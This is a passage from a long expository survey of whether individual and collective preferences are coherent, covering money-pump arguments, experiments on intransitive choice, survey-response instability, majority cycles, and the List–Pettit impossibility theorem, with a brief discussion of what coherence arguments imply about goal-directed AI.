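Gustafsson would object that the policy violates separability, because the free album is no longer available by the fourth offer and its earlier availability shouldn't matter. He considers sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, but finds nothing irrational about abandoning it when one has no preference either way. He may be right, but that only shows that rationality permits her to drop the policy. She also seems free to keep it, since it never requires her to choose something she likes less. If so, her preference gaps don't force her to lose anything, and the argument needed to show that they do.

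Thornley mainly disputed the claim, made by many writers on AI safety, that coherence theorems prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is about when a utility function can represent someone's preferences, not whether they will choose such a strategy. The "complete class theorem" does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

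Some commenters on Thornley's post thought the title was wrong. They said that the results it discusses are theorems about coherence, and that one might as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting because people can question their assumptions. Thornley replied that the label doesn't matter because, however we define a coherence theorem, either none exist or the ones that do don't support the conclusion about AI.

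Other commenters objected, more substantially, that someone who follows the policy for long enough will behave consistently, so an observer could describe her as having complete preferences, whatever goes on in her head. This matters if we only want to predict her choices. But if we want to know what she values, her keeping the egg doesn't show that she values it more than the album, or exactly as much, because she might have kept the album if the offers had come in a different order.

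So the case against cycles is much stronger than the case against gaps. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, and a person with gaps in their preferences can accept it.

### Describing the options finely enough to fit anything

The opposite worry is that coherence may be too easy to achieve. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would be cowardly.

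Maurice can say that this apparent cycle involves two ways of staying at home, since doing so is cowardly only when he turns down the mountains. If we treat these as different outcomes, his ranking is transitive. From best to worst, it is: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of the mountains.

Unfortunately, the same trick works for any pattern of choices, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Suppose a voter chooses Large State over Deficit, Deficit over Small State, and Small State over Large State. We can label each outcome with the alternative on offer, so that "Large State when Deficit was on offer" differs from "Large State when Small State was on offer". Her three choices now involve six different outcomes, each of which appears once. If we give each outcome she chose a utility of 1 and each one she rejected a utility of 0, she has maximised utility every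 time.

Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, so Maurice can still treat his two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. The mere availability of another option is not such a difference, so the voter needs some other reason to distinguish her outcomes. Perhaps she thinks that cutting services is cruel when the government could borrow to keep them, but acceptable when it could keep them only by raising taxes.

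Another problem is that Maurice's new ranking compares two options nobody could choose between. It puts staying at home when offered Rome above mountaineering, but the first is only available when mountaineering isn't. (Savage's theory similarly requires preferences over impossible options, such as lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.) Gustafsson suggests describing the outcome as staying at home without being a coward, since that is what Maurice may reasonably care about. Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering, so we can test whether his preferences are cyclic.

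Broome's answer requires us to judge some preferences irrational in themselves. Many decision theorists would like to avoid this. They hold moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends this view against Broome, partly on the ground that standard decision theory starts from a description of the problem that already captures what is relevant. But then somebody has to decide what is relevant before we can say whether a voter's preferences are coherent, and people who disagree about politics may disagree about that too.

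### Whole histories

The AI researcher Rohin Shah extended the worry by letting the description of an outcome include the whole history of the universe, rather than just one rejected option. If we know what an agent would do after every possible history, we can assign a utility of 1 to the action it would take at each moment and 0 to every other action. Any agent then maximises utility perfectly, even a robot that twitches at random.

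Shah argued that coherence alone doesn't show that an advanced AI would pursue goals. Grace (2021) disputes this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A common reply to Shah is that training an AI on its results would weed out a preference for going round in circles. That may well be true, but it depends on how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from the axioms. Similarly, we need evidence about a voter to conclude that she cares about taxes and services and not about the exact sequence of events that produces them.

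Possible worlds include their whole histories, so this problem affects preferences over worlds more than any others. The coffee drinker could get her one-lump cup back, but nobody can trade away a world and get it back, because the resulting world would include the exchange. Nobody ever chooses twice between complete worlds, because the first choice would settle everything, including every later choice.

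*a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who keeps moving from A to B to C and back to A, paying each time, and is content to do so may simply like that history of the world. Her preferences over whole histories therefore need not contain a cycle.

A money pump could still apply to some preferences over whole worlds. When the payment comes first, nobody has to trade anything back, so the four possible outcomes could in principle be complete worlds. But one person would have to be able to bring about any of the four by answering three offers, and most worlds that a voter might compare can't be brought about that way. Gustafsson notes that his argument works only if the outcomes can occur in the right sequence.

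Broome's principle also lets us treat two worlds as the same outcome if they differ only in which offers someone refused and rationality requires her to be indifferent to that difference. We can then look for cycles in her preferences among the outcomes that remain.

A person's behaviour alone can't show that her preferences are cyclic. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, makes this point even about ordinary options. If someone picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, the Y she rejected on Monday was not quite the Y she picked on Tuesday. Dreier proposes asking her whether she was drawing such distinctions. If she says no, we can call her inconsistent. So even those who distrust stated preferences may need to ask about them.

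### Hidden rankings and incommensurable values

Some people think that only stated preferences can be inconsistent. On their view, a preference over worlds is a ranking of worlds, and a ranking can't be circular, because one world can't be both better and worse than another. A person who feels torn about abortion has considerations on both sides, and many more that she hasn't yet thought through. When she describes her preferences, she may do a bad job of putting her rough habits of judgment into words. If she thought for longer, her description would come closer to the ranking she already had.

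This view explains many apparent contradictions. The voter who said yes to longer sentences in March and no in October had a coherent ranking, and only her answers seemed to conflict. But the argument shows at most that a person's ranking has no cycles if it is complete, not that she has a complete ranking. The coffee drinker is disposed to make three choices, which need not come from a ranking. Some people also stand by their Allais choices even though they understand the independence axiom. If we insist that they have misstated their real preferences, it's hard to see what evidence could count against the view.

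Others think the gaps are real, because people hold several values that no common scale can measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they object to the common practice of representing what a person wants by a single utility or reward function. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that rationality doesn't require them to put everything in one consistent order.

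They suggest that a model could give each option several numbers instead of one. Suppose a voter cares about liberty and security, and rates one package 7 for liberty and 3 for security, and another 4 for liberty and 6 for security. She prefers one package to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Neither package meets this condition, so she has a gap in her preferences. If we raise the first package's liberty rating to 7.1, the gap remains, as it did when we added a dollar to the egg. Her preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, but no single utility function can represent them.

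People trade liberty against security when they have to, and a utility function may describe them well enough in a narrow setting where they are willing to make that trade. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a function can be extended to everything a person values. If they are right, a voter who has to rank these two packages may choose a weighting in order to answer, and could reasonably have chosen another. Anyone who combines her ranking with other people's would then be counting a comparison she hadn't made until asked.

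## What surveys and experiments show about one person's preferences

Suppose a woman tells a pollster in March that she wants longer prison sentences, and in October that she doesn't. She may have no view and have answered more or less at random both times. She may have a steady view but have misread the question or answered carelessly one of those times. Or, like the voter in the prisons example, she may have changed her mind only about whether the state will build new prisons.

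Two answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but researchers can ask her again, ask related questions, or change what comes before the question. The table shows roughly what to expect in each case.

| | Asking again | Averaging many answers | Raising another issue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Answers match about as often as chance | The average stays unstable | Almost any cue can change the answer |
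| Noisy preference | Answers match more often than chance | The average is much more stable | No consistent effect |
| Preference that depends on other issues | Answers change when expectations about those issues change | The average can hide the dependence | A predictable effect, but only for related issues |

The same person can fit different rows on different issues.

### Choices that go round in circles

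Psychologists have mostly tested transitivity with small gambles, which they can offer to the same person many times. The best-known experiment is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a gave 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but added one chance in 24, so gamble e gave 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were easy to ignore. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours, and the better chance when they were far apart.

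Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight whose choices seemed to form cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of five gambles, a to e, 20 times. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Someone choosing at random would have picked each gamble about half the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky calculated that in five cases the violations of transitivity were too large to be due to chance. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

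Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble he or she chose more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), showed why this can mislead. They describe a university teacher who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. Her rankings, from nearest to furthest, are:

- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
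- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

If the student keeps offering her two places at a time, she will make each of these choices on two days out of three: the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking on each day is transitive. Her preference depends on where she is, but the student recorded only what she chose.

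Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore asked whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Let P(x, y) be the probability that she chooses x over y. By the same arithmetic as for overlapping majorities, her ranking must put x above y and y above z at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the time, and by transitivity it then puts x above z. So for any three options:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

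The teacher just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's student chose a over d 45 per cent of the time, d over e 85 per cent and a over e 15 per cent, and so fails, since 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is more than 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone who had a mixture of transitive rankings could fail by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for this, only one of Tversky's eight students clearly failed the test, even though Tversky had picked all eight because they seemed likely to have cycles.

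They also repeated the experiment with 18 of their own students, whom they didn't select in this way. Each student chose among three sets of five gambles, giving 54 sets of results. Only two clearly failed, both from the same student.

So most of these people could have had a transitive ranking at every moment. This is weaker than having a lasting preference. The teacher's rankings change for a reason, and we could describe them with a single rule. If a person's ranking of five gambles changes from one minute to the next for no reason she can give, each ranking may be transitive, but it's hard to say which one is hers.

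### Evidence for real cycles

Other psychologists think that Regenwetter and his colleagues explained away too much. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four later versions of his experiment, including the one with 18 unselected students. They tested the idea that people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, rather than valuing each gamble as a whole. This can produce cycles if a large difference counts for more than the smaller differences that add up to it.

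In a reanalysis of data from 116 people, models with cyclic preferences had strong support in 35 per cent of people by Tversky's standard, and in 23 per cent by the stricter inequality test. The sample included 26 people whom the original researchers had screened out and for whom there were no full results. Without them, the figures are 46 and 30 per cent, but the original researchers had picked 13 of the remaining 90 because those people seemed likely to have cyclic preferences.

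Economists have also studied how long people take to choose. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they find two options about equally good. If cycles came from mistakes, we would expect most to include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two earlier experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. Every choice was fast in 54 per cent of the cycles in the larger experiment and 90 per cent in the smaller one.

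Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They inferred that a person preferred x to y only if, for every time limit, she had chosen x within that limit at least as often as y. They looked at the groups of gambles in which this test settled every comparison. Half the participants had cycles in at least about 20 per cent of these groups in the larger experiment, and in at least about 9 per cent in the smaller one. They conclude that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles, provided that people take longer over close decisions.

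Experimenters can make cycles much more common by choosing the right gambles. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three amounts, all equally likely:

- Lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7.

All three lotteries pay $5 on average. But A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each in five cases out of nine. Anyone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that such cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on transitive preferences and noise.

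These experiments show that some people have cyclic preferences, but not that cycles are common in everyday choices. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that on average only 7.7 per cent of violations of choice consistency depended on intransitivity. In most of the others, people chose A over B and then B over A. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes three experiments in which people's choices were much more often transitive when the display helped them judge each option as a whole.

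That result may matter for politics, because a political package also has several parts. A voter might accept a series of small tax cuts, ignoring the small loss of services each time, and then prefer the original budget to the final one. She might avoid this if she saw the complete budgets side by side.

### Political answers that change between interviews

Researchers who study political opinions interview the same people months or years apart, and rarely offer them the same choice 20 times. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported on American voters interviewed repeatedly over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

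Poorly informed people often combined opinions in ways that looked odd to experts, and their answers changed from one interview to the next. Converse argued that if each of them had a well-organised but unusual view of politics, their answers should have been stable. People's loyalty to a party was far more stable than their opinion on any policy. The least stable policy opinions were about whether government or private business should be responsible for things like housing and utilities. Converse thought many people had never considered this question before the interview and would never consider it again until the next one.

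He concluded that large parts of the public had no meaningful opinions on such issues. But very different publics could produce that figure of 13 in 20. Perhaps 30 per cent of people have fixed opinions and the other 70 per cent toss a coin, so 65 per cent (30 + 35) give the same answer twice. Or perhaps everybody has an opinion but misreports it about 23 per cent of the time, in which case the share is 0.77² + 0.23², also about 65 per cent. A third interview wouldn't distinguish these publics, because in both 47.5 per cent of people would give the same answer all three times. With a fourth interview the figures would be 39 and 36 per cent, so only a large survey could tell them apart.

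Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that inconsistent answers are mostly noise, because someone with a steady opinion may interpret a vague question differently from one interview to the next. Achen estimated how much error this causes, applied the estimate to the main earlier study, and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions rather than the people.

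Interviewing the same people three times can help separate noise from real changes of opinion. Suppose the correlation between people's answers in one interview and the next is 0.4. If the survey is accurate and opinions gradually drift, the correlation between the first interview and the third should be about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If opinions are fixed and the answers are noisy, it should still be 0.4. In surveys with three and five interviews, almost all the instability was noise. So slow changes in people's expectations about other issues probably don't explain why their answers changed. Expectations that went up and down from week to week would be harder to rule out, because they would look like noise.

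### What averaging can and can't recover

If the problem is noise, it should shrink when we average several answers. Suppose any two answers that reflect the same attitude have a correlation of *r*, and the errors in them are unrelated. If we average *k* such answers and compare the result with the average of *k* others, the correlation is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.4, averaging ten answers raises the correlation to 4/4.6, or 0.87. In 2008, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this idea by combining many survey questions about each broad area of policy. They found that people's positions in these areas were much more stable than their answers to single questions.

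This is strong evidence against the view that most people answer political questions at random, since averaging random answers wouldn't produce a stable position. But some scholars still doubt that most people have stable opinions about policies, as opposed to general leanings. Someone may consistently lean left on economic policy but have no opinion about rent control. Averaging her answers to many economic questions would show her general leaning, but not whether she has a stable opinion on rent control, which is what she would vote on in a referendum.

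Averaging can also hide a preference that depends on other issues. Suppose the voter in the prisons example says yes to both measures in some interviews and no to both in others. Her average may be stable, and it will put her in the middle on crime, but this is misleading because she ranks the two mixed outcomes last.

### Conflicting reasons

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, complained that "measurement error" had become little more than another name for unexplained variation in people's answers. In a 1980 survey they examined, interviewers asked Americans whether the government should provide fewer services to reduce spending, or keep its existing services even if that meant no reduction. When interviewers asked the same people again six months later, 49 per cent gave the same answer, counting "middle" and "unsure" as answers. About 30 per cent would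 have done so by chance.

However, only 10 per cent switched sides. The others whose answers changed moved into or out of the middle, or became more or less sure. Among people who took a side both times, about 80 per cent took the same side, so the answers look less random than the overall figure suggests.

Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have reasons for favouring both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, a person thinks of a few of these reasons and answers based on them. Which reasons come to mind depends partly on chance, but she is more likely to think of those that the survey or the news recently brought up.

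The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed Vincent Sartori about whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry about people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He couldn't decide how much weight to give each consideration. He clearly had opinions, but if he hadn't settled on an answer, better questions wouldn't have uncovered one.

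People like Sartori are hard to place in the table above. If we averaged his answers over many interviews, we might find that he supported a guaranteed income 60 per cent of the time. That could mean that his reasons favour it on balance, or just that reasons in favour come to mind more easily. He may have a gap in his preferences, like the person who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If interviewers insist on an answer, a gap can make his answers change from one interview to the next, even if he fully understands the question and answers carefully.

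### What comes before the question

During the Cold War, researchers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. They asked a randomly chosen half of the sample this question on its own, and 37 per cent said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, and most said yes. In this half, 73 per cent then said yes to admitting communist reporters to the United States.

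Random noise can't explain a gap of 36 percentage points, because it would affect both halves equally. Zaller and Feldman would say that the earlier question made people think about fairness. The change might then suggest that many of them had no fixed view. But somebody with a perfectly coherent ranking could also have answered differently. Suppose she ranks the four possible packages like this, from best to worst:

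1. Both countries admit the other's reporters.
2. Neither does.
3. Only Russia admits reporters.
4. Only the United States admits reporters.

A respondent may change her answer to the question about communist reporters without changing her ranking, because her answer depends on what she assumes Russia will do. If she hears only that question, she may assume that Russia will keep Americans out, and say no. If she has just said that Russia should let Americans in, she may answer as if Russia had agreed, and say yes.

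The political scientist Dean Lacy developed this explanation in 2001. He argued that when people's preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another, the order of the questions can change their answers even if their preferences are coherent and stable. He supported this with survey evidence that order effects appeared on issues where people had such preferences. Interviewers can test the explanation by stating the other outcome in the question, such as "If Russia admits American reporters, should the United States admit Russian ones?" The order of the questions should then matter much less if the preference depends on what Russia does, but it should still matter if people are just responding to whatever they thought about last.

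Respondents sometimes answer a question about one issue according to their view of another. Converse asked a group of political elites whether schools that practised segregation should receive federal aid if Congress voted for aid to schools. Some said no because they opposed federal aid to any school, not necessarily because they opposed segregation. Converse set aside the 7 per cent of the group who showed signs of answering this way. Without their explanations, he would have counted them as opponents of segregated schools.

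Lacy's explanation doesn't account for every order effect. Zaller and Feldman also mention that people say they are less interested in politics just after an interviewer has asked them about obscure issues. Those questions don't change which policy outcomes the respondent has in mind. She is probably judging her interest by how well she answered the last few questions.

### Welfare and assistance to the poor

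Changing a single phrase can have an even larger effect. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked one random group whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and another whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, fewer than three in ten people in the first group said it spent too little, compared with more than six in ten in the second.

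Noise can't explain this either. People may have no real view and react to an unpopular word, or they may understand the two terms differently. "Welfare" may make them think of cash payments to adults who could work, while "assistance to the poor" may make them think of food, shelter and medical care as well. If so, the terms describe different sets of possible worlds, and a person can coherently rate one set higher than the other. Somebody like Sartori may also think about cheats when he hears "welfare" and injustice when he hears "assistance to the poor".

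If we asked the same person both questions side by side, she might explain which programmes she would expand and which she would cut. If she instead said that the two phrases meant the same thing to her, at least one of her answers would have to change. The split-sample experiment can't distinguish these cases because each person hears only one phrase.

### Spending less overall and more on most things

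Polls about the budget often produce the same contradiction as the example of the three wishes. In March 2023 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 60 per cent of American adults thought the federal government spent too much. But 65 per cent thought it spent too little on education, 63 per cent on health care and 62 per cent on Social Security. In another AP-NORC poll in January 2025, majorities again said the government spent too little on education, Social Security and Medicare.

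In the 2023 poll, the figures for total spending and education add up to 125 per cent. At least 25 per cent of adults must therefore have held both views, so the contradiction can't come only from the two majorities being made up of different people. But someone who wants to spend less in total and more on education can cut something else. About 70 per cent of respondents thought the government spent too much on aid to other countries. Foreign aid is only about 1 per cent of federal spending, and surveys have repeatedly found that Americans think it is far more. A person who believes it is a quarter of the budget can coherently expect to pay for better schools by cutting it. She is wrong about which packages are possible, and her answers don't show how she would rank the ones that are.

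In a 1998 study, the political scientist John Mark Hansen tested whether people have coherent preferences about the budget. He used a 1995 survey that asked about trade-offs. For example, interviewers asked whether people would cut domestic programmes in order to lower taxes, rather than just whether they wanted lower taxes. Hansen found that most people had fairly well-ordered preferences about taxes, spending and the deficit when they faced these trade-offs. This is hard to explain if people have no preferences about the budget. It suggests that much of the apparent contradiction in ordinary polls arises because the questions leave out the trade-offs.

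This result calls for caution because a person who turns down every proposed change will look perfectly consistent, since all her answers fit a ranking with the present budget at the top. She may have such a ranking, or she may just say no to anything with a cost.

The other problem is that each question is about a change to the present budget. Suppose a respondent would cut services to lower taxes, and would also borrow to pay for more services. Together, these changes could leave services as they are, with lower taxes and more borrowing. She can reject that combination without contradicting herself if her willingness to borrow depends on the level of taxes, because she was asked about borrowing only at the present level. To find out whether her preferences are consistent, an interviewer would have to ask her to rank the complete budgets.

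## How consistent voters produce an inconsistent majority

Even if everyone ranked the complete budgets and every ranking was transitive, a majority could prefer the first budget to the second while other majorities preferred the second to the third and the third to the first.

To see how, we can return to Small State, Large State and Deficit and divide the public into three equal groups. Each group cares most about one thing and uses another to break ties.

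| Group | Cares most about | Breaks ties by | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | more services | balanced budget | Large State, Deficit, Small State |
| Taxes | lower taxes | more services | Deficit, Small State, Large State |
| Balance | balanced budget | lower taxes | Small State, Large State, Deficit |

The Services and Balance groups prefer Large State to Deficit. The Services and Taxes groups prefer Deficit to Small State. The Taxes and Balance groups prefer Small State to Large State. Each of these majorities is two thirds of the public, and together they form a majority cycle. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. (The university teacher who always chose the nearest meeting place had the same pattern of rankings, spread over three days instead of three groups.)

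Whichever package the government adopts, two thirds of the public would prefer a particular alternative. If parliament votes on two of the packages and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. The Borda score doesn't help, because all three packages get the same score.

The inequality that Regenwetter and his colleagues used to test one person's choices also limits the size of these majorities. If every voter's ranking is transitive, the three majorities can't total more than 200 per cent. So if a poll found a cycle with 70 per cent in favour of each comparison, at least 10 per cent of respondents must have given cyclic answers.

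### Remain, Soft Brexit and Hard Brexit

The United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union offered only two options, Remain and Leave, but there were several ways to leave. In a 2019 article, List imagines a public split into three equal groups:

- Some people prefer Soft Brexit to Remain, and Remain to Hard Brexit. They think the government should deliver Brexit but fear the consequences of a hard one.
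- Others prefer Remain to Hard Brexit, and Hard Brexit to Soft Brexit, which they see as the worst of both worlds.
- The rest prefer Hard Brexit to Soft Brexit, and Soft Brexit to Remain. For them, the harder the Brexit, the better.

Two thirds then prefer Soft Brexit to Remain, two thirds prefer Remain to Hard Brexit, and two thirds prefer Hard Brexit to Soft Brexit. List uses this split as a hypothetical example, not as a description of what British voters wanted.

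Shortly before the referendum, the economist Jonathan Portes had described a possible cycle that ran the other way. He supposed that the Vote Leave campaign turned out to be right and a majority preferred a "straight Leave" to Remain. He thought a majority would probably also prefer the "Norway option" (leaving the EU but staying in its single market) to a straight Leave, and Remain to the Norway option. If we treat a straight Leave as Hard Brexit and the Norway option as Soft Brexit, his cycle reverses all three majorities in List's example.

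One of Portes's readers doubted that a straight Leave would have beaten Remain, since some Leave voters presumably preferred the Norway option. Leave won with only about 52 per cent of the vote, so Remain would have beaten a straight Leave if one in twenty Leave voters preferred Remain to that option and no Remain voters had the opposite preference. On Portes's other assumptions, Remain would then have beaten both alternatives, so there would have been no cycle.

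A cycle in either direction requires some people to rank Soft Brexit last, because any two majorities of the same electorate have at least one voter in common. If one majority prefers Remain to Hard Brexit and another prefers Hard Brexit to Soft Brexit, anyone in both ranks Soft Brexit last. In a cycle like Portes's, majorities prefer Hard Brexit to Remain and Remain to Soft Brexit, so anyone in both also ranks Soft Brexit last. If everyone had seen Soft Brexit as a compromise and ranked it first or second, there could have been no cycle. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked, because each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite on either side.

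### Majorities without a shared reason

Even with only two options, majorities can contradict themselves if we also ask people for their reasons. List gives a hypothetical example in which everyone agrees that the country should leave if and only if sovereignty, the economy or immigration provides a compelling reason to. Suppose people's judgments are as follows.

| Share of voters | Sovereignty reason? | Economic reason? | Immigration reason? | Leave? |
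|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | yes | no | no | yes |
| 20% | no | yes | no | yes |
| 20% | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40% | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (80%) | no (80%) | no (80%) | yes (60%) |

A majority wants to leave, but 80 per cent reject each of the reasons for doing so. No voter has made a mistake. This becomes a problem when the government has to decide how to leave. People who care only about immigration would reject a deal that kept free movement, while people who want to leave for economic reasons might insist on staying in the single market. The government can't tell from the result of the vote which of them to listen to.

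Legal scholars had already noticed the same problem in courts with several judges, and they call it the doctrinal paradox. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if the contract was valid and he did what it forbade. One judge thinks both conditions hold. Another thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't do what it forbade. The third thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but the contract wasn't valid. If the judges vote on the verdict, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on each condition and then apply the law, he loses, because two of the three judges accept each condition.

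In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition gets two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise. If they voted on the conditions and followed the results, they would adopt a plan that none of them supports.

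The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit also imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending. If different majorities carried the first two votes, the members may well vote no. The party will then have a programme that it can't carry out without borrowing.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

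A similar problem, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorsky, arises when people vote for parties. Suppose parties X and Y disagree on three issues, and each voter supports the party she agrees with on at least two.

| Share of voters | Taxes | Health | Defence | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
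| Majority | Y (60%) | Y (60%) | Y (60%) | X (60%) |

Party X wins the election with 60 per cent of the vote, although 60 per cent of voters agree with Party Y on taxes, 60 per cent on health and 60 per cent on defence. If X's leaders claimed that the public had endorsed their platform, they would be wrong about every item in it. An opinion poll on the three issues would seem to contradict the election result, even if everyone answered truthfully and voted for the party they preferred.

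Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, compares this with the problem in the court. In both cases each person's answers are consistent, but the combined result isn't. But judges must follow the law in getting from the conditions to a verdict, whereas voters can weigh issues as they like. If the people who agree with X on taxes and health cared mainly about defence, they would vote for Y, and X would lose with 40 per cent. So to know whether an election result conflicts with the public's views on the issues, we also need to know how much each issue matters to each voter.

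### The List–Pettit theorem

All these examples use majority rule, so we might hope that a different rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules can't. Suppose a group of two or more people has to make judgments about *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and the negation of each. List and Pettit ask for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
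- It treats voters alike, so the result doesn't change if two people swap all their judgments.
- It treats propositions alike. Whatever pattern of votes is enough for the group to accept one proposition is enough for it to accept any other.
- It always gives the group judgments that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

No rule meets all of these conditions. The proof for three people uses the same judgments as the court case, with *p* for "the contract was valid" and *q* for "the defendant did what the contract forbade".

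| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | not (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
| Carla | no | yes | no | yes |
| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule treats voters alike, so its verdict on a proposition can only depend on how many people accept it. It also treats propositions alike, so it must require the same number of votes for each. We can therefore ask whether two votes out of three are enough.

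If they are, the group accepts *p*, *q* and "not (*p* and *q*)", which contradict one another. If they aren't, the group accepts none of the three. But its judgments must be complete, so it must then accept "*p* and *q*". That implies *p*, so the group must also accept *p*, which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

For a larger group with an odd number of members, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both. The three propositions that had two votes each still have equal numbers of votes, so the same argument works. If the number of members is even, we can have half accept "*p* and *q*" and half reject it. That proposition and its negation then have equal numbers of votes, so the group must accept both or neither.

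Kenneth Arrow had already proved a similar theorem about combining rankings. List and Pettit's result means that no rule of this kind can guarantee that a group will avoid contradicting itself whatever its members think, though it doesn't mean that groups usually contradict themselves.

The most questionable condition is that the rule must treat propositions alike, which List and Pettit admit is demanding. The judges could reasonably say that the verdict isn't a separate question, because the law makes it depend on the other two. But people don't always agree on which propositions should determine the others. Some would judge each reason for leaving the EU and then draw a conclusion, while others are surer that the country should leave than they are of any particular reason.

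### Whether there is a single majority

A reader of *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the doctrinal paradox, objected that no single majority contradicts itself, because a different pair of voters forms the majority on each question. Anna and Ben accept *p*, Anna and Carla accept *q*, and Ben and Carla reject "*p* and *q*". The reader compared calling the majority inconsistent to arguing that if someone believes *p* and someone believes *q*, then someone must believe both.

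Contradictory poll results don't by themselves show that the public is confused, because voters who are each consistent can still produce an inconsistent majority. List and Pettit would agree that the paradox arises because different groups of voters form the majorities on different questions.

But some groups need a single set of judgments to act on. In the post's example, the executors of a trust vote separately on whether a plan meets the letter of the founder's instructions and whether it meets their spirit, to show that they have checked both. The critic answered that this was a bad rule and that the executors should just vote on the plan. That may be right for the trust, which has only one decision to make. It doesn't help the party that voted for tax cuts in January and defence spending in June, because the party had to decide both questions. Even if different people made up each majority,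 the party can't pay for both.

### List's trilemma

List (2011), in *The Logical Space of Democracy*, sets out the conflict in a form that doesn't depend on treating propositions alike. He starts with three things that people commonly expect of a democratic procedure:

- Robustness to pluralism: it works whatever people think, as long as each person's judgments are complete and consistent.
- Basic majoritarianism: it never accepts a proposition unless a majority accepts it.
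- Collective rationality: its results are complete and consistent.

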